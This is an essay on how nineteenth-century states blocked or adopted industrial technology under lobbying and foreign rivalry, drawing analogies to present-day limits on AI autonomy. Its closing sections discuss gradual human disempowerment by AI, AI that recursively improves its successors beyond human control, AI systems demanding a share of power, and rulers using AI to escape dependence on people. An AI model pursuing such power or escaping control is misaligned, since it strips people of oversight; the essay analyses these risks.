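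In China, foreign merchants opened a railway between Shanghai and the port of Woosung in 1876. The Qing authorities bought it the next year and tore it up. The merchants had built the line without permission, so officials were defending China's right to decide what foreigners could build there, not just acting out of hostility to machines.

China's slow progress over the following decades is easier to interpret. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) describes resistance to railways from junk owners and from officials who profited from the canal boats that carried tribute rice. Opponents blew up bridges. Officials withheld permits, kept lines off the best terrain or insisted on Chinese-made parts. By 1899 China had 829 kilometres of track. Spain, with about a nineteenth of China's area, had thirteen times as much.

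### Do vested interests usually slow technology?

A few memorable cases can't show how common such resistance is. Comin and Hobijn looked for a general pattern in records of 20 technologies across 23 industrial countries over about two centuries. Nobody has measured lobbying over so long a period, so they tested for it indirectly.

One argument is that producers will lobby against a new technology only if the old one can still compete with it. The Bessemer process made five tons of steel in half an hour, while the older crucible method took two weeks to make fifty pounds. No plausible regulation could have kept crucible steel competitive. But in 1893 steamships were only about a fifth faster than the best sailing ships, so the owners of sailing ships had reason to lobby against them. If lobbying matters, a government that is easy to lobby should slow the spread of steamships much more than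 the spread of Bessemer steel. If such a government simply manages the economy badly, it should slow both.

Comin and Hobijn used four measures of how easy a government was to lobby: how democratic it was, whether the military ran it, how effective its courts were and how independent its legislature was. They expected an independent legislature to make lobbying easier, because its members could sell favours without answering to anyone above them. All four measures had the predicted effect. After allowing for differences between technologies and dates, they calculated that lobbying accounted for about half of the remaining variation in how far technologies with a close competitor had spread.

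That is a very large effect to infer without observing any lobbying. When they compared each country only with itself over time, the estimates for democracy and military rule fell by about half. Under one of their two ways of classifying technologies, those estimates were no longer statistically significant, though the estimate for the legislature still was. The sample also includes only countries that eventually became rich, so it leaves out the places where resistance may have done the most harm. Earlier work by Comin and Hobijn found that schooling, openness to trade and experience with preceding technologies also affect how fast a country adopts new ones.

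The test bears only indirectly on Austria and Russia. Comin and Hobijn note that it cannot detect rulers who block a technology to stay in power, so it may understate the total effect of political resistance. They class passenger railways with Bessemer steel among the technologies that lobbies could not stop, since early trains were about ten times as fast as the road travel they replaced. Yet Francis I and Kankrin delayed them, which suggests that they were protecting the regime rather than the incomes of coach owners.

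### When an invader lifted the restrictions

An ideal experiment would lift the restrictions in some of a group of similar territories, for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects, and then compare how the territories developed. The French occupation of parts of western and northern Germany after 1792 came close to this. The French abolished guilds and serfdom there and made nobles and commoners equal before the law. They wanted to break the power of local aristocrats and protect France's borders, and had no particular plan to foster industry. Some of the restrictions had certainly mattered, since guilds in Cologne and Aachen had considerably delayed the use of new spinning and weaving machines.

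*The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) compared 19 German territories by the number of years each spent under French rule, from none to 19. It measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. In 1850, a generation after the French left, their rule had made no detectable difference. By 1900, 19 years of French rule was associated with an urban share about 12 percentage points higher, when the regional average was 40 per cent.

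The 12-point estimate is uncertain. The main comparison covers only the 13 territories west of the river Elbe, and the margin of error includes zero. Taken together, the effects after 1800 are borderline statistically significant if larger territories count for more, and far from significant if all count equally. Leaving out the coal-rich Ruhr lowers the estimate only to about 10 points but makes it even less certain. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the reforms clearly did no harm, and that the evidence of benefit is significant only in some versions of the test.

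Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reject even that. They argue that the study misdates the reforms, and that coal production, which began in several regions shortly after 1840, better explains where German industry grew.

*Can Institutional Transplants Work?* (Edwards, 2021) uses much more detailed data, from more than 400 Prussian counties. Western Prussia was ahead of the east before the French arrived. For example, a mechanised spinning mill opened at Ratingen in the Rhineland in 1784. The French mostly occupied the west, so a comparison that ignores its earlier lead will wrongly attribute that lead to French rule. After allowing for regional differences, Edwards found no benefit from French rule.

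Donges, Meier and Silva (2023) reached the opposite conclusion by counting patents. German counties that the French had occupied longest had more than twice as many patents per head as unoccupied ones. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, they argue that France had not simply taken the most promising regions. After Napoleon's defeat, Prussia wanted prosperous Saxony but had to settle for the Rhineland and Westphalia, which rulers of the time thought less promising. Those rulers may have been wrong. According to Edwards, 14 of the 16 industrial districts that existed around 1800 in what became Prussian territory were in the Rhineland or Westphalia.

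Edwards attributes the west's early lead partly to weak landlords and to rural industries that the town guilds could not control, and thinks that powerful landlords damaged both farming and enterprise in the east. The disagreement is about whether abolishing these restrictions by decree, in many places for only three to six years, made a measurable difference a century later. The old restrictions may have done economic harm even if the French reforms did little to undo it.

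If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, the benefit of the reforms took more than half a century to appear. They attribute the delay to the fact that the reforms made it easier to start a business and use new industrial methods, but most of those methods reached Germany only after 1850. A restriction can therefore seem harmless for decades, until it stops people from using a new technology.

### Russia after serfdom

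The end of serfdom in Russia offers a cleaner test, because it happened everywhere at once but affected some provinces far more than others. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2018) compares how conditions changed after 1861 in provinces with larger and smaller shares of serfs. If emancipation helped, conditions should have improved most where the share had been highest.

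Russia's abolition of serfdom substantially raised farm productivity, industrial output and peasants' nutrition. Provinces that had relied mainly on serfs partly caught up with those that had used free labour. Markevich and Zhuravskaya think better incentives were the likely reason farming improved so quickly. Serfs had good reason not to produce more, because their landlord could then demand more from them the following year. But the reform also put land under the control of village communes, and productivity grew more slowly where the communes periodically redistributed it.

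In a working-paper version of the study, Markevich and Zhuravskaya estimate that Russia would have been about 50 per cent richer in 1913 if it had freed the serfs in 1820, four decades earlier than it did. That would have raised Russian income on Maddison's scale from 33 to about 50, closing a little under a third of the gap with Germany, which was at 86. The estimate is rough because it uses differences between provinces to infer what would have happened to a whole country over ninety years.

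The figure also measures something broader than the blocking of technology. Serfdom was much older than the steam engine, and the tsars had reasons for keeping it that had nothing to do with factories. We therefore can't use the figure to work out what Kankrin's opposition to railways cost.

### How much of the loss came from blocking?

Adopting technology late was expensive in the nineteenth century, whatever the reason for the delay. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) finds that delays in adopting new technologies account for a significant part of the divergence in countries' incomes during that century. In the twentieth century, the divergence came from differences in how intensively countries used the technologies they had adopted.

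If Austria and Russia had matched Germany's growth between 1820 and 1870, income per head in 1870 would have been about 17 per cent higher in Austria and about 20 per cent higher in Russia. Blocking probably explains only part of these gaps, because both countries also differed from Germany in coal, distance and schooling, and in Russia the effect of blocking is hard to separate from that of serfdom. But the comparison may understate the damage, since Germany itself resisted industry early on and some of the harm may have come after 1870. A loss of around a tenth of income by 1870 seems plausible for each country, though the evidence is also consistent with almost no loss in Austria and a much larger one in Russia.

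Even the full difference between Austrian and German growth was only about a third of a percentage point a year. Nobody at the time could have measured that, and both Francis I and Nicholas I died before the gap with Germany had grown wide. Austria stopped blocking industry after a revolution, and Russia after losing a war, not because their people had become relatively poor.

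## Did foreign rivals force blocking states to give way?

Defeat by a foreign power can end a policy of blocking technology in two ways. The winner may take over the country (selection), or the loser may copy the winner (imitation under threat). Between 1839 and 1860, Russia, Japan and China each faced industrial powers they could not defeat. All three survived as states and changed policy, though Russia began within a year and China took most of a lifetime.

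| | Shock | Main changes of policy | Delay | What the country lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Defeat in the Crimean War, 1856 | Railway programme, 1857; end of serfdom, 1861 | 1 to 5 years | Southern Bessarabia; its Black Sea fleet, until 1871 |
| Japan | Arrival of American warships, 1853 | New government, 1868; first railway, 1872 | 15 to 19 years | The ruling shogunate; control of its tariffs, until 1911 |
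| China | Defeat by Britain, 1842 | Arsenals and shipyards, from 1861; broad reform, from 1901 | 19 to 59 years | Hong Kong, Taiwan and other territory; the dynasty, in 1912 |

### Russia and Sweden

Russia fought most of the Crimean War on its own soil, but its enemies could supply their armies more easily. Russia had no railway south of Moscow, so its supplies crossed the steppe by ox cart, while British and French steamships unloaded near the front. In early 1855, British contractors built a railway from the harbour to the siege lines around Sevastopol in about seven weeks. Most Russian infantrymen also carried smooth-bore muskets and faced rifles with several times the range.

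Nicholas I died during the war, and his son Alexander II made peace in March 1856. In January 1857 he chartered a company to build about 4,000 kilometres of main line. Russia had about 1,600 kilometres of track in 1860 and almost 23,000 in 1880.

The army also had a reason to want serfdom gone. A serf who became a soldier left his owner for good, so the government could not send men home as a reserve after a few years of training. It had to keep a huge army in peacetime and still ran short of trained men in war. Dmitry Milyutin, a general who later became war minister, made this argument in 1856, and the historian Alfred Rieber considers it the main motive for emancipation. But Alexander gave the Moscow nobles a different reason that year, telling them it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for the serfs to abolish it from below. Short-service conscription came only in 1874,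 rather late if the army's needs were decisive.

Russia also got a new ruler at almost the same time as it was defeated, so we can't tell whether Nicholas would have changed course. Acemoglu and Robinson stress how effectively the Russian and Japanese elites carried out reform once they wanted it, which suggests they had mostly lacked the will before.

The same war changed policy in Sweden, more than a thousand miles from the fighting. Milner and Solstad write in *Technological Change and the International System* that the Swedish parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared that industry would weaken their political position. A count twice got royal permission to build railways privately but failed to raise the money both times.

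The Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Sweden's parliament met in late November and soon approved large public investment in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on them. A Danish writer had already discussed the military use of railways in 1834, so what had changed by 1853 was how dangerous Europe looked.

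### Japan and China

Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay in July 1853 with four American warships, two of them steamers, and returned the next year with a bigger squadron. Japan's government, the Tokugawa shogunate, signed a treaty without a battle. Further treaties in 1858 opened more ports, took away Japan's control of its tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

The shogunate began to copy the West. It lifted its ban on building large ships within months, opened a naval school with Dutch instructors in 1855 and started a modern shipyard in 1865. But giving in to foreigners had discredited it. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Choshu, fought Western warships in 1863 and 1864. They lost, bought Western weapons and led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868.

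The new government ruled in the name of the Emperor Meiji. It abolished the domains in 1871, opened the first railway in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. In 1876 it ended the stipends of the samurai, the warrior class from which most of its own leaders came.

So the foreign threat led to change in Japan largely by bringing in new rulers, who had less to lose from change. This fits the political replacement effect only loosely, because the shogunate's enemies had campaigned to expel foreigners and attacked it for yielding to them, not for holding back technology. Probably few of them expected to run the most Westernising government in Asia.

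China came under foreign pressure earlier but did less in response. Britain won the First Opium War in 1842, took Hong Kong and forced China to open five ports to trade, yet the Qing court changed little. The scholar Wei Yuan urged China to learn Western techniques in order to resist the West, but his book attracted more interest in Japan than in China.

In 1860 British and French troops occupied Beijing and burned the emperor's Summer Palace. Over the next few years Qing officials set up a foreign ministry, arsenals, shipyards and a language school. They wanted modern weapons without changing the monarchy, the bureaucracy or the examinations that selected its members. They also needed the weapons to fight the Taiping rebellion, one of the deadliest wars of the century, which lasted until 1864.

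Japan's victory over China in 1895 showed how little this had achieved. In 1898 the young Guangxu emperor issued reform decrees for about a hundred days, until the Empress Dowager Cixi confined him and cancelled most of them. Foreign troops occupied Beijing again in 1900, and Cixi's government then adopted many of the same reforms. It abolished the examinations in 1905 and built a modern army.

Units of that army mutinied in October 1911, after a dispute over railway ownership had turned Sichuan province against the court. The last emperor abdicated four months later. Reform did endanger the dynasty, as some officials had feared, but by then refusing reform was no safer.

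### Why Britain protected its machines

Britain had no industrial country to catch up with, but rivalry may have influenced its policy too. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that rulers had usually sided with threatened craftsmen because they feared unemployed craftsmen would riot. Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589, reportedly because it would ruin hand knitters. In Frey's account, eighteenth-century British governments had come to fear falling behind other nations more than riots at home, so they sided with the owners of machines.

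After crowds smashed cotton machinery in Lancashire in 1779, local magistrates resolved that destroying the machines would only move them abroad and hurt British trade. Parliament made machine breaking a capital crime. In 1812 the government deployed about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal four years earlier. Britain also banned exports of much industrial machinery until 1843, which makes sense only if ministers saw machines as a national advantage.

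But mill owners and merchants had plenty of influence in London and could have obtained the same protection without a foreign rival. France faced the same wars, but the historian Jeff Horn argues that its governments after 1789 were too afraid of their workers to crush machine breaking as Britain did, and that this slowed mechanisation. If he is right, rivalry helped machine owners where the government already felt able to confront the people who opposed them, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict.

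### Two centuries of competition

Case histories like these tend to feature governments that responded, so they exaggerate how reliably a threat makes governments respond. Milner and Solstad looked for a general pattern in records of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They calculated the annual growth in units per head for each country, and dropped a technology once its heaviest user began to abandon it.

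They compared this with how unevenly power was spread among states. A state's power in a given year is its average share of the world total for six things: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. If $\pi_i$ is the share of state *i* and there are *n* states, the concentration of power is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \pi_i^2-\tfrac1n}{1-\tfrac1n}}$$

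The index is 0 when all states have equal power and 1 when one state has all of it. Suppose there are 150 states, two of them hold a fifth of world power each, and the rest share the remainder equally. The index is then about 0.28. If three states split the same two-fifths equally, it falls to about 0.22. Since 1816 the actual index has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

Milner and Solstad found that countries took up new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states. A fall of one standard deviation in their index of concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, raises the average growth in use from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. Over twenty years, the number of units per head would grow to about 2.3 times its starting level at the slower rate and about 3 times at the faster one. Comparable changes in how democratic a country was, or in whether it was at war, made less difference.

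In their explanation, firms that dislike a new technology and consumers who want it both lobby the government with offers of support, and everyone wants the country to do well in disputes abroad. When one country is far stronger than the other, the weaker one backs down, so slightly better technology changes nothing. Better technology matters most against a rival of similar strength. A country meets more such rivals when power is evenly spread, and then even the firms that dislike the technology have less reason to resist it. In 1931, ten years before Germany invaded, Stalin expressed the fear of losing to foreign rivals. In a speech they quote, he said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up, and that "either we do it, or we shall go under."

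To check the direction of cause and effect, Milner and Solstad used a Granger test, which checks whether the past of one series helps to predict a second series better than the second's own past does alone. Changes in concentration helped to predict later changes in adoption, but adoption did not help to predict concentration. The link grew about 20 per cent stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign enemy. The link also held when they removed steel and energy from the measure of power, which matters because both depend on technology.

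The evidence is weaker than the sample of more than 80,000 observations suggests. The concentration index is the same for every country in a given year, so there are only 188 years of data on it, and it swung widely only a few times, mostly after great wars. Anything else that changed worldwide at those times could explain the result. Milner and Solstad expect that separating cause from effect here will always be difficult, and a Granger test shows only that one thing precedes another.

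Restricted supply, rather than a lack of fear, may also explain why adoption slows when two or three governments hold most of the power. Those governments can more easily agree to keep technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, and adoption would then slow however frightened other governments were. Milner and Solstad think this matters mainly for the most advanced and military technologies. Fear also fits poorly with their finding that rising military spending by neighbours and great powers had a much smaller effect than the worldwide index, since one would expect governments to worry most about the armies nearest to them.

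The study is about waves in which many countries adopt many technologies at once. Milner and Solstad say they are not trying to explain why one country adopts faster than another, and they don't test whether slow adopters were conquered. In the detailed data, their variables together account for only about 9 per cent of the variation. A government can keep blocking technology in a competitive period, or stop blocking it in a calm one, without contradicting their findings.

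### Which states disappeared?

The case for selection looks strongest in early modern Europe. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted some 500 more or less independent political units there in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that war drove the change. As armies became more expensive, rulers needed taxes to pay for them and officials to collect the taxes. States that could raise both money and soldiers on a large scale eventually outlasted those that could not.

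Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), gives conquest a smaller role. Late medieval Europe had kingdoms, city-states such as Venice, and leagues of trading towns such as the Hanseatic League. Kings could impose common coins, weights and courts over a wide area, which made trade cheaper. They also preferred to deal with rulers who had fixed borders and could make their subjects keep a treaty, which the Hanseatic League could not. Some towns left the league for the protection of territorial states, and other rulers copied royal methods. On this account, much of the variety disappeared through imitation or exclusion rather than defeat in battle.

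Competition between states also worked slowly. The Hanseatic League held its last general assembly in 1669, and Venice survived until 1797. The political scientist Scott Abramson, who mapped European borders from 1100 to 1790, found that small states continued to thrive for most of that time, especially in rich urban regions. Many vanished only when Napoleon reorganised Germany and when Germany and Italy unified.

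Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, whether or not the map changes. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that one state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. That is a risk of roughly half a per cent a year for each state, or more than one in five over half a century. About a quarter of all states died violently at some point, and about half of those later came back.

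A state's odds of survival depended heavily on its location. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal 2004) found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. A state's power was only weakly linked to its survival.

Poland is the standard example of a buffer state. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it between 1772 and 1795. Poland was weak, but in 1791 it adopted a constitution meant to strengthen the government, and Russia invaded the next year to overturn it. A backward country can therefore be destroyed because it has begun to reform, if its neighbours want it to stay weak.

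Recent work with a broader definition of a state supports this. *How States Die* (Lemke 2025) includes territories that governed themselves without diplomatic recognition, and finds no relationship between a state's strength and its death. Its chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* again finds that buffer states are more likely to die, partly because they lose more wars. Gleditsch notes in a review of the book that defeat raised the risk of death. These findings do not rule out a role for technology, because strength covers much more than machinery. Some weak states may also have survived because they reformed in time.

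Korea is the clearest case of a country that resisted the industrial world and lost its independence. Its rulers kept out most foreigners until Japan forced a treaty on them in 1876, and Japan annexed the country in 1910. But Korea was also a buffer state, and Japan had already fought both China and Russia over it.

Many Asian and African states had no such rivals around them and still lost their independence. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later annexed all three. Fazal finds that states with only commercial treaties were more likely to lose their independence than those that hosted embassies and consulates from the colonial powers. Industrial weapons made such conquests much easier, so states that Europeans did not accept as full members of their system were often eliminated.

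In large states that the great powers recognised, backwardness usually ended a policy or a dynasty before it ended the state. This was true of Russia, Japan and China, and of the Ottoman Empire for most of the nineteenth century, though it broke up after the First World War. Small or unrecognised states often disappeared before their governments had much chance to copy anyone.

### Does the protection still hold?

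Violent state death almost ceased after 1945. Exceptions include North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, although neither changed borders. Fazal attributes the decline mainly to a norm against conquest, which the UN Charter made law and the United States helped enforce. Nuclear weapons also helped by making war more dangerous, as did open trade by letting governments buy what they had once needed to seize.

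This removed much of the old penalty for falling behind. The political scientist Boaz Atzili, whose work Fazal cites, argues that secure borders let weak governments neglect their defences. Mobutu Sese Seko could plunder Zaire for decades without needing an army strong enough to keep his neighbours out. A nineteenth-century ruler who governed that badly would have had more reason to fear invasion.

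Conquest still happens, though. The political scientist Dan Altman counts 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*. Since 1945 the typical attempt has changed from fighting a war for a large territory to quickly seizing a small one and hoping the victim will not fight back.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was on the scale of earlier wars of conquest. Fazal writes in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) that the norm against conquest is now crumbling, and that other powers may try the same if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly with international recognition. The United States now defends the norm less reliably. In November 2026 it suggested that Ukraine cede territory in return for NATO membership, according to President Zelenskyy in Euronews' *US floats Ukraine ceding land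 in exchange for NATO membership* (2026). Ukraine rejected a U.S. plan the same month that would have let Russia claim it had captured all of Donetsk and Luhansk, according to Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026).

Schultz (2025), in *Holding the World Together?*, is less alarmed about the world as a whole. About 80 per cent of pairs of neighbouring countries have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago, and settled borders seldom come back into dispute. Only 24 pairs, about 7 per cent, have an active dispute that has involved military force or threats in the past two decades. Schultz expects trouble mainly where it already exists. If conquest declined because land matters less to a modern economy, it should also stay uncommon even if the United States stops opposing it.

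That seems the better bet for most countries, but not for those with a powerful neighbour that already claims their land. Ukraine and Taiwan have much more to fear from military weakness than Portugal does. Yet even Ukraine still has its own government and foreign policy after more than four years of full-scale war.

A country can keep its territory and still be forced to change its policies. The Soviet Union annexed nothing when it invaded Hungary in 1956, but it installed a government that would stay in the Warsaw Pact. In January 2026, as WashU's *Why international law forbids forcible seizure of territory* recounts, President Trump removed the president of Venezuela. Venezuela survived as a state under a different president. A country that restricts AI autonomy today runs little risk of annexation unless a strong neighbour wants its territory, but a stronger state could still force it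 to change its laws.

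## Are limits on AI autonomy the same kind of act?

Friedrich von Gentz, an adviser to Metternich, was unusually frank about why Austria's rulers distrusted industry. Acemoglu quotes him as saying they did not want ordinary people to become well-off and independent. "How could we otherwise rule over them?" Gentz asked. Nobody defends human approval rules for AI that way. A legislator who wants doctors to confirm an AI system's diagnoses usually hopes to protect patients, and perhaps doctors' jobs.

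When a country blocks a factory, the immediate loss is what the factory would have produced, whether the decision came from an emperor afraid of the workers or from voters worried about smoke. But the motive affects who would have to change their minds before the country could lift the restriction, and whether lifting it would leave people better off.

### Who restricts AI, and why

Francis I decided against railways, and his subjects, who had no say, suffered the consequences. In a democracy, legislators, regulators, courts, unions and professional bodies set limits on AI, and voters can at least replace the legislators. Krusell and Rios-Rull's model, in which voters protect the value of their own skills, fits democracies better than the political replacement effect does.

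Voters also care about things other than income. Mills reports that Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told an interviewer that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." Many people would rather have a person decide whether they go to prison or keep their children. If they understand the drawbacks and still prefer it, their slower courts aren't a mistake in the way Austria's lack of railways was.

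They may not know the cost, though, and some hostility to AI has little to do with autonomy. Castro cites a survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. A rule requiring human approval would not address either complaint.

### The technology or its unsupervised use

Francis I refused the railway, whereas a human approval rule allows the technology but keeps a person in charge of it. The British Factory Acts, from the same period, are a better comparison. An act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited older children's hours and created inspectors to check compliance. The economist Nassau Senior warned in 1837 that a ten-hour day would destroy the mills' profits. Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day anyway in 1847, and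 the British cotton industry kept growing for decades. Senior's prediction was badly wrong, although Britain was far enough ahead of its competitors to survive a mistake.

The Locomotive Act of 1865 is a less encouraging example. It required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on a British road. Like a human approval rule, the act allowed the technology but required a person to be involved. It also held vehicles to walking pace, which removed most of the reason to own one. By the time Parliament freed light vehicles from such rules in 1896, French and German firms led the world in motor cars, though the law was probably only one reason for their lead.

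The more a technology's value depends on working without a person, the more of that value a human approval rule removes. A radiologist who confirms an AI system's reading of a scan may add a few minutes to a treatment that lasts months. But if someone had to approve every order from a high-speed trading system, there would be little point in running it.

### Who gets hurt if it goes wrong?

Steam boiler explosions killed people nearby, so countries that refused steam engines avoided those deaths. Some AI failures also harm only the country that uses the technology. If an automated benefits office wrongly cuts off payments, it harms that country's own claimants, and a neighbour that restricts such systems avoids the mistake. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory leaves out this benefit of restriction.

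Other AI failures cross borders. In October 2026 a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). A human approval rule at those companies would not have protected them from someone else's agents. Castro reports Dario Amodei's worry about a larger danger of this kind, that AI systems building their own successors could improve faster than people can control. If that happened in a permissive country, restrictive countries would suffer too. An agreement among the leading countries could achieve much more against such dangers than a restriction in one country, which achieves little by itself.

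Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that harms often spread so widely. *Liberalism Forever*, their defence of markets and democracy as the best way to govern the far future, argues that most side effects of an activity are local, as with car crashes, and that the ones most likely to reach everybody are benefits, such as scientific discoveries. If that holds for AI, restrictive countries avoid most of the accidents and still get some of the discoveries. But software spreads much more easily than the damage from a car crash, so the example offers little reassurance about cyberattacks.

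### When the technology protects the ruler

The nineteenth-century rulers blocked industry because they expected it to make them easier to remove. Rulers may expect AI to make them harder to remove. A government needs officials to carry out its orders, soldiers to enforce them and workers to fund it through taxes, and any of these people can refuse. The tsar fell in 1917 after the Petrograd garrison joined the crowds it was supposed to disperse. AI systems that process files, monitor the streets and control weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters.

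Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that new technology never strengthens a ruler's hold on office. If it did, adopting it would bring the ruler more revenue and more security in office, and no ruler in the model would block it.

Acemoglu's lecture allows for a middle course, in which a ruling elite accepts a technology in a form that protects its power, for instance with more surveillance or with the best new positions reserved for itself. He mentions Egypt, where generals became business owners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an elite earns 10 a year if it blocks a technology. If it adopts the technology, it earns 12 in the first year, then has an even chance of either keeping that income or losing power and earning 4 a year from then on. Its expected income after the first year is 8 a year, so it blocks the technology unless it values each year's income at less than half of the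 previous year's. Now suppose that surveillance would cut the risk of losing power to one in ten, but lower the elite's income from adopting to 11.5 a year. Its expected income after the first year is then 10.75 a year, so it earns more by adopting both in the first year and afterward, and it adopts however much it cares about the future.

In that case the government wants the technology and citizens have good reason to object. A law that keeps humans in charge of arrests or of firing on crowds would protect the public from its rulers, which is nearly the reverse of what Francis I did.

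AI could also endanger a ruler. Whoever controls the systems that run an army could use them in a coup, and a ruler may not trust the company that built them. A ruler who fears a coup might therefore automate surveillance of ordinary citizens but keep trusted people in charge of the palace guard.

### How a state can win while its people lose

Kulveit and colleagues built a general theory on this kind of dependence in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system tries to seize control and there is no sudden jump in AI capabilities.

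Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments broadly serve people today partly because people push them to, by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without people. A state that needs healthy, educated workers has a reason to pay for schools and hospitals, whatever its leaders think of the public. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

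AI that does the same work more cheaply would remove that support. It would also weaken protest and voting, because a strike doesn't hurt an employer who no longer needs the strikers' work, and voters can't easily supervise agencies whose decisions they no longer understand.

Competition makes this hard to avoid. Firms that keep people involved in decisions would have higher costs than firms that don't, and governments would fear falling behind rivals that had automated their administration and armed forces. Each step could make sense for whoever takes it. Losses in one area would also cause losses in others. For instance, companies that earn their money from AI could spend that money lobbying for laws that favour more AI, and a government that taxes those companies would have a reason to agree.

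Kulveit and colleagues think the process could eventually leave people unable to influence anything important, and perhaps unable to secure even food and shelter. They regard that as a permanent catastrophe for humanity.

Oil states offer a rough preview. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens' taxes less, and many political scientists think this helps explain why so many oil-rich countries are autocracies. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. That suggests the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal.

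If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a state's success and its people's welfare could diverge with AI in a way they rarely did with railways. Industrial states came to need mass armies and literate workers, so as they grew stronger they also had more reason to look after their people, however badly factory owners treated them at first. A state that delegates to AI might grow richer and more powerful while its people lose influence over it. A rival that restricts AI would then be outcompeted in wealth and power, but its people might be better off.

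Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in some fields and taxing the revenue that AI generates. They admit that such measures mean losing some of AI's benefits, and that the temptation to evade them grows with the loss. The competition they describe could therefore undermine these measures.

### Could voters take the power back?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) doubts that everyone would lose control this way. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and the computers, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders could coordinate. Because the process is gradual, people could respond to problems as they appeared. Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to AI may be good if the AI reliably pursues what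 people want.

But he does expect power to become highly concentrated among the people who own capital and run governments and AI companies. He thinks a future in which all humans lose power, even though developers have learned to make AI do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Most citizens would be only a little better off losing their influence to a few dozen people than losing it along with everyone else.

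Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic about ordinary voters. They compare today's pessimists with Marx, who correctly saw that industry was pushing wages down and concentrating wealth but did not foresee how democracies would respond. A politician who needs millions of votes will find it cheaper to offer schools, roads and research that benefit everyone than to bribe each voter. Voters also only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best.

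Goldstein and Salib's argument is weakest on redistribution. It draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites accepted democracy because they feared revolution and needed a believable way to promise redistribution. Goldstein and Salib concede that if the risk of revolution fell to zero, elites would have no special reason to redistribute. They reply, not very reassuringly, that new technology may also put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary people, and that AI systems with goals of their own might demand a share.

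The dispute depends on why governments obey elections. A president who loses an election and ignores the result needs police, judges and officials to cooperate, and many would refuse. If AI systems did those jobs and followed the president's orders, the vote would be much harder to enforce. Formal authority can long outlast real power. Britain's tax office, for example, still collects money in the King's name, though he has no say in how the government spends it.

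English kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne. People would probably notice too, and for now they have far more leverage than those kings did. It is therefore sensible to rely on voters to correct mistakes in medicine, banking or transport, where a bad policy leaves their power intact. Relying on them to take back control of the police and the army is much riskier once the government no longer needs human officers.

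### Self-interest dressed as safety

The comparison with blocked industry is stronger when the people arguing for restrictions depend on the work for their income, because they have a financial reason to call the machine unsafe. When American railways switched from steam to diesel, firemen no longer had coal to shovel, but their union insisted on keeping a fireman in the cab, partly as a second lookout. In 1963 an arbitration board set up by Congress let the railways phase out about 90 per cent of firemen's jobs in freight trains and yards. A doctors' or lawyers' association that wants a licensed professional to approve every AI decision has a similar interest, though its members may also sincerely believe that AI would be dangerous without that approval.

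Many of the early warnings about factories were correct. Machinery crushed children's hands and cotton dust ruined workers' lungs. So saying that people once had the same worries about factories isn't a good reply to worries about AI. The useful lesson is that Britain kept its factories and dealt with the dangers through inspection and limits on working hours.

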